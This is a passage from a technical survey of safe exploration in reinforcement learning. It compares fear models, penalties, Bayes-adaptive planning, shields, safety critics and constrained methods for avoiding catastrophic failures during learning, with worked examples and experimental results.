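Removing the randomness didn't help while the network was still learning, which points to forgetting as the cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A designer can stop the forgetting by freezing the network, but has to choose a good moment. The penalty in this experiment was large enough, and the agent failed because its value estimates did not stay accurate.

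Saunders and colleagues couldn't run exactly the same test in Space Invaders, because their DQN converted every reward to $+1$ or $-1$. This common technique stabilises learning but rules out a penalty larger than everything else the agent can earn.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm saves the states within that radius in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so the dangerous examples never fade from its data. The Q-network then learns towards the target

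$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. The extra term penalises the agent for approaching danger, even when its own network has forgotten why.

This could make the agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues proved that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. They used $\lambda=40$ in Adventure Seeker, where the bound is useful only if $\epsilon$ is below 2.5%.

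Every agent with a fear model stopped dying in Adventure Seeker within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, the result depended on the fear radius. With a radius of five steps, some agents survived for millions of steps and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model penalised only the last five steps before a failure, when the agent was already outside the viability kernel and could no longer save the pole. The agent needed a warning while it was still inside the kernel, and a radius of 20 steps worked much better.

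Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three Atari games tested and reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as a plain DQN. The fear model learns from past catastrophes, so it does nothing to prevent the first one.

A simpler idea is to replay old failures more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this on their toy problems and found no improvement over the plain DQN. *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. Restarting some episodes from positions that had previously led to a crash made it navigate more cautiously but didn't raise its average reward. By contrast, *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends storing safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and oversampling the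 unsafe one.

Another approach keeps some of the agent's memory outside the network. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021), the agent saves actions that took it from danger back to safety. When it gets into a similar situation, it looks up the best of those actions.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, also tried to avoid the first failure. They gave the agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour. A memory network compares the agent's recent observations with these examples and produces a negative reward when they match. The agent learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated pavement task, where death ends the episode without a penalty. However, someone who already knows the danger has to supply the examples.

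### Measuring safety during training

The safety cost of a finished policy doesn't show how many failures occurred during training. The usual measure of safety during training is the cost rate, which is the average safety cost per step. Ray and colleagues also compared cost rates.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the cost rate does not distinguish one long violation from many short ones. A robot that spends 24 steps in a row inside a hazard has the same total cost as one that clips the edge eight times for three steps each. They consider the long violation more dangerous and less informative, since the second robot learns more about where the boundary lies.

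Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For a batch $D$ of episodes, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, $d_\tau$, divides by the episode's length, $l_\tau$, and keeps the highest value:

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

EMCC is the average of this over many batches. In the experiments, Eckel and colleagues reported it separately for each third of training and averaged only the worst tenth of the batches. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the first robot would score 0.024 and the second 0.003.

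Cost rate and EMCC can rank algorithms differently. In one task, agents had to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle. CPO and a risk-averse version of soft actor-critic both had a cost rate of 0.11, but their EMCC values in the last third of training were 0.20 and 0.50 respectively. In another task, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC (0.21 against 0.58).

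The second comparison is weaker than it looks because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch in that task and soft actor-critic only one, and the maximum of 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value for one. The difference in batch size also tended to raise CPO's score in the first comparison, so its lower score there is more convincing. A low EMCC doesn't guarantee safety. In three versions of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian had some of the lowest values late in training because it had settled on a short path through the forbidden zone. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure alongside the total cost.

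EMCC also works poorly for failures that end the episode, such as a fall. The longest run of unsafe steps is then always 1, so the score depends only on how soon the agent fails. A plain count of such failures is more useful.

### An agent that plans to learn

The best defence of penalties is that these agents learned from whatever happened to them without allowing for the penalties they would incur while learning, so they were not minimising expected cost. An agent that took those penalties into account would explore cautiously without a separate constraint.

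Bayes-adaptive planning makes this precise. The agent begins with a prior, which gives a probability to each way the environment might work, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe how to turn this into an ordinary MDP. The state becomes a pair $\langle s,h\rangle$, where $s$ is the agent's situation and $h$ is the history of everything it has seen and done. If the agent takes action $a$, the probability of reaching $s'$ is an average over the possible environments $P$, weighted by the agent's current beliefs:

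$$P^+\big(\langle s,h\rangle,a,\langle s',has'\rangle\big)=\int P(s,a,s')\;p(P\mid h)\,dP$$

Here $has'$ is the old history with the new action and state added. This larger MDP has no unknown probabilities, so in principle the agent can find the best plan before it acts. An action that reveals something useful leads to a state where the agent knows more, and the plan automatically takes that benefit into account.

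On the ledge that may be cracked, the history reduces to one number, the probability $b$ of a crack, which starts at 0.1. If the ledge is cracked, each crossing carries a 0.1 probability of a fall. A fall raises $b$ to 1, and a safe crossing lowers it only slightly, to 0.091. Suppose that the robot can also inspect the ledge, which takes 2 steps and always gives the right answer. If a fall costs more than 50, the robot should cross a sound ledge and take the detour round a cracked one. For a single trip, the expected cost of inspecting first is

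$$2+0.9\times 5+0.1\times 10=7.5$$

The detour costs 10. Crossing without an inspection costs $5+0.01\,C$, which is more than 7.5 when $C$ is above 250. With any larger penalty, the robot inspects the ledge first and never risks a fall, although nobody gave it a safety constraint or told it to explore carefully. (Under a limit on the risk of each crossing, a robot could do better by refusing a free inspection, whereas this one is willing to pay for it.)

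For other values of $b$, inspecting costs $7+5b$. This is less than the detour if $b$ is below 0.6, and less than crossing blind if

$$C>50+\frac{20}{b}$$

A larger penalty therefore makes the robot inspect even when a crack is less likely. With a penalty of 1,000, it inspects if the probability of a crack is above about 0.02, and with a penalty of 10,000, it inspects if the probability is above 0.002.

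A planner that uses only the average fall probability never inspects the ledge, because it treats the 0.01 as a fixed property of the ledge. In its model, an inspection adds 2 steps and changes nothing else. With a penalty of 400, it crosses, for an expected loss of 9. With a penalty of 1,000, it takes the detour, for a loss of 10. The Bayes-adaptive robot's expected loss is 7.5 in both cases.

Thompson sampling, a popular method that needs much less computation, draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. In the ledge example, it draws a sound ledge nine times in ten and crosses; otherwise it takes the detour. Its expected loss on the first trip is $5.5+0.009\,C$, or 14.5 with a penalty of 1,000. It also never inspects the ledge, because the ledge's condition is already known in each environment it draws. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez,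 Silver and Dayan, 2014) gives a similar example and shows that a large enough penalty makes Thompson sampling arbitrarily bad, while a Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well as always choosing the safe action.

They also compared the methods on a task using real data on 8,124 mushrooms. The agent sees a mushroom's colour, smell and other attributes and decides whether to eat it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one and 0 for ignoring a mushroom. Just over half are edible, so eating at random gives an average reward of about −4.6 per mushroom. Without any initial examples, an approximate Bayes-adaptive planner earned a positive total reward over 150 steps, enough to sample at most 75 mushrooms. Thompson sampling with the same statistical model did worse, even when both methods began with 15 labelled mushrooms.

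### What the reply needs

The robot's prior must give enough probability to the danger. If the robot starts out certain that the ledge is sound, $b$ is zero and no penalty will make it inspect. If it merely underestimates the danger, with $b=0.001$, it inspects only if $C$ is above 20,050. The prior doesn't have to be exactly right, though. In the mushroom task, the planner's model assumed generally that mushrooms come in groups with similar attributes, and the data did not come from that model.

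Planning over beliefs about the environment doesn't correct mistakes in the cost function. If a fall does as much damage as 10,000 steps but the designer sets $C$ to 100, the robot will cross without first checking whether it is safe. If the designer forgets a type of failure, its penalty is zero and the robot has no reason to investigate it.

In their 2014 paper, Guez and colleagues call exact Bayes-optimal planning intractable even for tiny state spaces. Twenty ledges, each known to be sound, known to be cracked or not yet inspected, have about 3.5 billion possible combinations, without counting the robot's position or what it learned by crossing ledges it hadn't inspected.

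BAMCP, an approximate planning method, samples one environment at a time from the agent's beliefs, simulates an episode in it and uses the result to update a search tree. With enough simulations, it converges to the Bayes-optimal choice. On a standard maze problem, it scored 965 with up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, compared with 818 for the best earlier method. It can also handle an infinite grid if the prior has a convenient structure. Both tasks are much simpler than driving a car, and the convergence guarantee doesn't cover how good the plan is after a limited number of simulations.

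Even with all of this, the agent may choose to risk failure. Suppose that no inspection is available, a fall carries a penalty of 1,000, and the robot can be repaired afterward. If it has at least 18 trips to make, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to start crossing and switch to the detour only after a fall. Over 18 trips, this plan has an 8.5% chance of a fall. The earlier robot explored without danger because it had a harmless test with only a small penalty.

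A designer may also want to give bad outcomes more weight than they get in an average. With a penalty of 200, crossing blind costs 7 on average and inspecting costs 7.5, so a planner that minimises expected cost crosses blind. But the worst 1% of blind crossings cost 205 each, while a trip with an inspection never costs more than 12. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) proposes that Bayes-adaptive agents optimise the average of their worst outcomes. This guards against both ignorance of the environment and bad luck, but the agent no longer minimises expected cost.

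### When a better prior is less safe

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the prior matters. Their agent had to cross a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 squares. Each move went in the chosen direction 96% of the time and in a random different direction the rest of the time. The agent could see which squares within two steps were unsafe, but had to learn how slippery the bridge was.

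This agent is simpler than a Bayes-adaptive planner because it doesn't calculate the value of information. It uses its beliefs to estimate the risk of each action over the next two steps, adds a margin for uncertainty, and rules out actions above a set limit. If every action is over the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

The researchers tried three priors. The uninformative prior gave all outcomes of a move equal probability. The weak prior gave the intended direction a probability of 75%, and the accurate prior gave it its true probability, 96%. The table shows averages over ten agents with five possible actions.

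| Agent | Risk limit | Episodes | Failures | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative prior | 0.01 | 1,500 | 417.9 | 506.0 |
| Uninformative prior | 0.33 | 500 | 54.2 | 404.3 |
| Weak prior | 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 | 384.6 |
| Accurate prior | 0.01 | 500 | 14.4 | 407.4 |
| Accurate prior | 0.0033 | 500 | 1.1 | 421.3 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 990.5 | 414.6 |

With the same limit of 0.01, the agent with the accurate prior failed almost 30 times as often as the one with the weak prior. The agent with the accurate prior estimated a 1% chance of slipping into an unsafe square from the square next to it, which was low enough for it to walk there. The agent with the weak prior overestimated this chance at 6.25%, so it kept one square further away and failed less often. Lowering the limit to 0.0033 made the agent with the accurate prior nearly as safe, and it also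 crossed successfully more often.

The uninformative prior caused problems under a strict limit. Near an unsafe square, every action looked too risky, so the agent picked one at random. If that action did no harm, its estimated risk fell, and the agent kept choosing it. On one square beside the danger, that action was to stay put, so the agent stayed there until it slipped off.

All the cautious agents failed less often per episode than the Q-learner, but they could also see nearby unsafe squares and had a rule for avoiding them. The advantage of the weak prior also depended on the task. With diagonal moves added, the weak prior led to slightly fewer failures than the accurate prior (14.5 against 15.4) but far fewer successful crossings (17.6 against 391.7).

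## How safe exploration methods limit failures during learning

An agent that knows nothing about a danger has to run into it at least once to learn to avoid it. Safe exploration methods prevent some of these first failures by giving the agent information in advance, such as a rough map, a known safe area, a model of the brakes or a tested policy. A fair comparison with large penalties requires giving the penalized agent the same information.

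### Keeping a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, proposes a method that keeps an agent out of states it can't come back from. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. A helicopter can't recover from a crash, so the usual guarantees of efficient exploration don't apply to it.

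The agent starts at a home state $s_0$ with beliefs about how the environment might work. At some random time $T$ the designer calls it back. The designer also chooses a safety level $\delta$, for example 0.98. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big]\;\ge\;\delta$$

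Here $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three simpler definitions of safety. One definition labels certain states or actions as unsafe, but an action can be safe to take once and unsafe to take repeatedly. Suppose each crossing of a ledge carries a 0.1 probability of a fall. A robot that crosses once, waits on the far side and crosses back at the recall gets home with probability $0.9\times 0.9=0.81$, which satisfies a safety level of 0.8. A robot that walks back and forth until the recall will almost certainly fall if the recall comes late. Both robots take the same action in the same state, so a list of forbidden actions can't rule out the second robot's behavior without also ruling out the first's.

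Another definition of safety requires only that a route back probably exists. In a counterexample to this definition, the agent is certain that there is a way back from a distant state, but it thinks two routes are equally likely to be the right one. Any return policy it chooses has only a 50% chance of working.

Planning with average probabilities can also make an unsafe route look safe. Suppose a gate on a robot's way home is either permanently open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of opening the gate, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get through. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of never getting through.

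Applying the full definition exactly is NP-hard. The proof builds a route home out of a logic puzzle called 3SAT, which consists of many clauses with three conditions each. The route has one stage per clause and three ways through each stage, each of which is open only if a certain condition is true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Strictly, this shows that it is hard to check whether a particular trip is safe, because the agent in the construction could also stay at home.)

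Moldovan and Abbeel therefore settle for a bound that is easy to compute. They plan with the average model after all, but subtract something wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. The correction for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\}\big]$$

where $P$ is the unknown transition probability and $\bar P$ is its average. The correction is zero when the agent knows the probabilities and negative otherwise. For a gate that is open with probability $p$, it comes to $-2p(1-p)$ per push. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home by pushing repeatedly then satisfies

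$$v=p+(1-p)\,v-2p(1-p)$$

which gives $v=2p-1$. With $p=0.8$, the corrected estimate is 0.6, the true chance is 0.8, and the average model without the correction gives 1. The bound errs on the side of caution, here by doubling the probability of getting stuck. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in a small grid world.

After every step, the algorithm works out the best return policy from each state. It then looks for the policy that explores the most while keeping the estimated chance of return above $\delta$. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which a linear program can solve.

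Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily drive into a crater it couldn't leave. It began with height estimates from orbit and measured the ground around it more accurately as it drove. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

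| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious safe explorer. It did just as badly with a safety level of 0.98 when it used the average model without the correction. This result comes from a single map, but safe explorers also uncovered more of the terrain in randomly generated grid worlds.

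A Bayes-adaptive planner with the same beliefs would also have avoided the crater, even without an explicit penalty, because a stuck rover collects no further rewards for exploring. But such planning is intractable on a map of 5,000 squares. An alternative that takes less computation is to keep Moldovan and Abbeel's bound but replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of estimated risk of not getting home. The bound is a sum of rewards over steps, so the resulting problem is an ordinary MDP. The rover would then take larger risks where there was more to learn, instead of keeping to the 0.98 limit everywhere. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the beliefs about the terrain and the allowance for uncertainty, and a penalty can use both.

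Being able to return to the starting point is also only part of safety, since a robot can knock someone over and still drive back. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can include other requirements, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, but someone then has to define that set.

### Growing a safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, start from a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe and expand it. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but doesn't know the safety measure $r(s)$, which must stay above a threshold $h$. The agent can take noisy measurements of $r$ in the states it visits.

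The method depends on smoothness. If the safety measure can't change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a good measurement in one place guarantees something about the places nearby. The agent certifies a new state $s$ when some state $s'$ in its present safe set satisfies

$$l(s')-L\,d(s,s')\;\ge\;h$$

where $l(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the safety measure at $s'$ and $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states.

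For example, suppose a robot needs ground with a firmness of at least 2, and firmness changes by at most 0.5 per metre. At its starting point it measures 4, with a margin of error of 0.5, so the lower estimate is 3.5. That certifies all the ground within

$$\frac{3.5-2}{0.5}=3\text{ metres}$$

The robot walks 3 metres and measures 3.4, give or take 0.4. The lower estimate is 3.0, which is enough to certify another 2 metres as safe. At the 5-metre mark it measures 2.7, give or take 0.3, which is enough for only 0.8 metres more. If the ground is divided into one-metre squares, the robot can't yet enter the next one. But it can measure again where it stands, and if this reduces the margin of error to 0.1, the lower estimate rises to 2.6 and the robot can enter the next square.

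The agent may enter a certified state only if it can reach that state from its safe set and return through certified states. This rule keeps it out of a crater it couldn't leave, even if the crater's floor is firm. Among the states it may visit, the agent considers those where a favorable measurement could certify more states, and goes to the one it is least sure about.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. They estimate the safety measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values between measurements and gives a margin of error for each prediction. The guarantee depends on the smoothness assumption, because the method can't predict sudden changes such as a crack in a ledge. If firmness in the example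 could really change by 1 per metre, the ground 3 metres from the start might have a firmness of only 0.5, and the robot would walk on to it.

In another simulated Mars test, on an area of 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck almost at once. One that ignored the slope limit drove over the edge of a crater. A version that measured wherever it was least certain, even if this could not open up new ground, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

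This test used less cautious settings than the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed the margin of error at about 1.4 standard deviations and certified states directly from the Gaussian process, without the smoothness limit. They aimed for safety in each round rather than over the whole run, so small risks can add up over hundreds of rounds. They note that Moldovan and Abbeel also aimed for safety in each round.

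A penalised planner with the same Gaussian process would also start near home and work outwards, since the risk is lowest there. But if a shortcut saved 5 steps and had a 0.001 probability of soft ground, a planner with a penalty of 1,000 would take it, while SafeMDP would wait until it could certify the ground as safe. The planner would also ignore safe ground that was of no use to its task, whereas SafeMDP's only task is exploration, so it surveys everything it can reach.

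### Checking each action first

A filter between the agent and the environment replaces actions that look dangerous. If the designer has a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, the filter can check every action against it before the agent acts, and is then called a shield. Simão and colleagues mention work in formal methods (mathematical proofs about software and machines) that uses prior knowledge of the environment in this way to keep exploration safe.

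A shield for a car needs little more than a model of the brakes. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, can slow down by 5 m/s every second and chooses an action once a second. If it holds its speed, it travels 10 metres before its next choice and then needs another 10 to stop, so the shield permits this if the nearest obstacle is at least 20 metres away. If it accelerates to 12 m/s, it travels 11 metres and then needs 14.4 to stop, or 25.4 in total. With a wall 22 metres ahead, the shield lets the car brake or hold its speed but not accelerate. In effect, the shield permits every action that keeps the car in the viability kernel.

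A planner with the same model and a large enough penalty would also stay in the kernel, by the theorem of Massiani and colleagues. The shield's advantage is that it works from the first step, regardless of what the learner has worked out so far. A neural network that has just started training picks its actions more or less at random, and a penalty can't change this until the network has learned from it. The shield also lets the learner try any action that passes the check, which is convenient for algorithms that need some randomness.

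Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, built a filter that needs no model. The agent receives only a signal marking each failure, which it uses to train a second network, the safety critic, to estimate the probability $Q_C(s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ will end in failure. Training deliberately raises the estimates for actions that the current policy favours but that are rare in the data. This makes the agent pessimistic about what it hasn't tried, whereas R-MAX and similar explorers are optimistic.

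Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the critic's estimate is below the threshold

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat V_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V_C$ is the recent failure rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permitted rate of 0.03 and a recent rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If an action fails the test, the agent draws another. If none has passed after 100 draws, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The policy itself also trains under a Lagrange multiplier.

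Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this in simulation on two navigation tasks, two tasks where a robot arm pushes a block, and a walking task with a four-legged robot. It reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. But it didn't eliminate failures, even when the permitted failure rate was zero. The critic is inaccurate at first, and without other information the agent has to fail a few times to train it. The failure rate typically fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

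The method comes with an upper bound on the failure probability after each update, but the bound says little in practice. One of its terms is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ limits how far an update can move the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With the paper's settings of $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so a change in risk of 0.001 already adds 1.4 to the bound on a probability. The bound is useful only if the critic's deliberate overestimate is large enough to cancel this term, and an overestimate that large may leave the agent with hardly any action that passes the test.

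In the comparison, a standard learner with a fixed penalty of 10 for each failure had more failures during training than the agent with the critic. But no other penalty was tried, and the standard learner had no pessimistic critic to flag untested actions as risky. A fairer comparison would use a learner that subtracts a multiple of the critic's estimate from the value of each action. This learner would have the same information as the agent with the critic, and would differ only in accepting a somewhat riskier action when the reward was high enough.

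In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues also gave the agents 1,000 examples, each labelled to show whether the car was in a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the agent with the conservative critic improved the most.

### A penalty with a model behind it

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), minimises an ordinary expected cost with a heavy penalty for failure, without using limits or filters. It reduces failures during learning because the agent first experiences many failures in a learned model.

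The agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It runs its current policy for an episode in the real environment and stores the data.
2. It trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the present state and action.
3. It recalculates the penalty from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, using the formula for a sufficient penalty.
4. It starts from states it has really visited, imagines what would happen over the next 10 steps, and improves its policy on a mixture of real and imagined data.

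Ten steps may be enough even if the task is much longer, just as a driver only has to look far enough ahead to be able to stop in time. A short horizon also limits how much the model's errors build up, since each prediction becomes the input for the next.

Besides determinism and a limit on the time to failure, which the penalty formula already assumed, the theorem behind the method requires the learned model to be calibrated. This means that the model predicts a set of possible next states and the true one is always among them. The agent then assumes the worst state in each set:

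$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\,\max_{a'}\,Q(s',a')$$

Here $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of predicted next states. If the lowest possible reward per step is $r_{\min}$ and some action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action with the highest value is certain to be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent needs one action whose value is not negative. In unfamiliar states these sets are large, the worst case is usually a failure, and there may be no such action.

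The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, because the practical version relaxes these conditions. Thomas and colleagues found that assuming the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore, so they averaged over the networks' predictions instead. The agent also collects its first data with random actions, before it has a model.

The SMBPO experiments used four simulated robots, which were a one-legged hopper, a "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. SMBPO matched or beat the rewards of four safe methods that had no model of the environment, three of which used a Lagrange multiplier, and it had a fraction of their violations. The same model-based algorithm without a penalty learned about as fast as SMBPO but failed more often. Raising the penalty by hand substantially reduced failures but slowed learning.

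This is the most direct evidence that a penalty can make learning itself safer. The agent can respond to a penalty its model predicts without incurring it first. However, the experiments don't show that a penalty is better than a constraint, because none of the constrained methods had a model to plan with.

Unlike the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, SMBPO also needs the designer to supply a test for unsafe states, which the agent applies to states predicted by its model. This test is easy to write when failure means that a robot's body is close to the ground. If a harm were hard to define in advance, the agent could not recognise it in the model's predictions, and the size of the penalty would make no difference.

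### Keeping within a risk budget from the start

Some methods guarantee that the agent keeps to a risk budget in every episode, including the first. Simão and colleagues do this with AlwaysSafe, which relies on the fact that safety often depends on only a few features of a situation. Whether a robot arm overheats, for example, might depend on how much it has moved recently but not on where its target is. An expert must supply an accurate model of these features, and the agent learns the rest.

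The agent can use this partial model to calculate a policy that is certain to stay within the budget, but this policy may perform poorly because it ignores everything that doesn't affect safety. The agent also uses all its data to calculate a second policy, meant to perform better. It follows the second policy only if that policy would stay within the budget in every environment consistent with the data so far. Otherwise, the agent can plan with a lower budget and try again. If that doesn't help, it uses the first policy.

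Most learners in constrained MDPs assume that uncertain risks are low, which leads to violations. In an example from Simão and colleagues, an agent reaches a particular state with probability 0.9, and a tempting action there costs 1. If the limit on expected cost is 0.1, the agent may take this action with probability at most $0.1/0.9=0.111$. Suppose it knows only that the probability of reaching the state is between 0.7 and 1. An optimistic agent assumes 0.7 and takes the action with probability 0.143, so its true expected cost is 0.129, which is above the limit.

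In a cliff-walking task, AlwaysSafe never exceeded its safety limit, while an optimistic learner did so for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward while learning. But every feature of that task affected safety, so the "partial" model that Simão and colleagues gave AlwaysSafe described the whole environment except the rewards. A planner with that much knowledge and a well-chosen penalty could also have avoided the edge from the start. In two other small tasks, where the partial model was much simpler than the environment, only the version of AlwaysSafe that tightened its own limit reached the best performance without violations.

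Instead of a partial model, an agent can start with a policy that is already safe. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the expected cost of this policy is strictly below the limit. The agent repeats the policy until it has enough data to judge others. It then chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of their cost. With high probability it never exceeds the limit, and its total loss of reward grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

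Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let the agent try new policies from the first episode by mixing them with the safe one. They also allow the task losses to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Write $d$ for the risk budget, $c_0$ for the risk of the safe policy and $w$ for a pessimistic estimate of the risk of the new one. When $w$ is above the budget, the agent uses the safe policy with probability

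$$\frac{w-d}{w-c_0}$$

and the new policy otherwise. This makes the expected risk exactly $d$ if the new policy is as bad as the estimate, and lower if it isn't.

On the original ledge, the detour is the safe policy, with $c_0=0$, and the budget is 0.005. At first the robot has no data on the ledge, so $w=1$ and it crosses on one trip in 200. If its data lower the estimate to 0.02, it crosses on a quarter of its trips. As the estimate approaches the true value of 0.01, the share of trips on which it crosses approaches half, which is the best policy for that budget. The robot stays within its budget throughout learning.

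The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it limits the expected risk as calculated before the coin toss. On the one trip in 200 when the robot first tries the ledge, the method would permit a crossing even if it were certain to end in a fall. "Zero violation" means the agent never exceeds its allowed failure rate, so it may still fail.

Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without a suitable starting policy or a similar assumption, no algorithm can both learn efficiently and stay within its limit throughout, even when it only chooses repeatedly among a few options. They argue that such a policy is often available in practice, because doing nothing usually breaks no rules. Without one, an agent can still keep its total violation below a constant, however long it runs. In Liu and colleagues' version of this result, episodes below the limit can offset those above it, whereas Stradi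 and colleagues apply a stricter standard and count only the excesses.

The margin by which the starting policy meets the limit determines how fast the agent can learn. If the detour itself had a risk of 0.004, the robot could at first try the ledge on only about one trip in 1,000. Zuo and Stradi (October 2026) largely solved this problem in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the small margin to search for a policy with a larger one, staying within the limit throughout, and then uses that policy as its new starting point. They also proved that no safe algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

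Suppose an agent runs for a million episodes and starts with a margin of 0.01, while the safest policy has a margin of 0.5. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the size of the environment, the 2024 bound on the agent's total loss is 10 million. Zuo and Stradi's closer analysis of the same algorithm lowers the bound to 100,000, and the bound for MA-OPS is 2,200.

A fixed penalty can't offer a guarantee of this kind. The difference is fairly small if the agent knows its environment, because planning under a limit becomes an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the remaining budget, as McMahan (2025) shows in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In an unknown environment, a penalised planner needs prior beliefs to decide whether to try the ledge, and its failure rate depends on how good those beliefs are. The constrained methods need no prior,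 and their guarantees hold in every environment that satisfies their assumptions. A designer who has promised a regulator at most one fall in 200 trips, from the first day on, has a good reason to use a constrained method.

Neither Liu and colleagues' algorithm nor the one that mixes policies works with a risk budget of zero, the strictest requirement. Both need a starting policy with a risk strictly below the limit, and no policy has a risk below zero. The theorems also assume that the agent observes the cost of its actions and that every episode starts afresh, regardless of what happened in the previous one. The second assumption fails if a robot falls into the gap and can't start another episode.

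## What no learner can guarantee without outside help

A robot that can't start again after a fall, and starts without a safe policy, faces a harder problem than the ones those algorithms solve. An action it has never tried may be excellent or ruinous, and neither a penalty nor a constraint helps it predict which.

### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has two actions. Action $a$ earns 1 per step and leaves the agent where it is. Action $b$ takes it into a trap, where it earns nothing forever. In a second environment, the roles of the two actions are swapped.

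When the agent makes its first choice, it has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments. If it picks $b$ with probability $q$, it enters the trap immediately with probability $q$ in the first environment and $1-q$ in the second, and one of these probabilities is at least a half.

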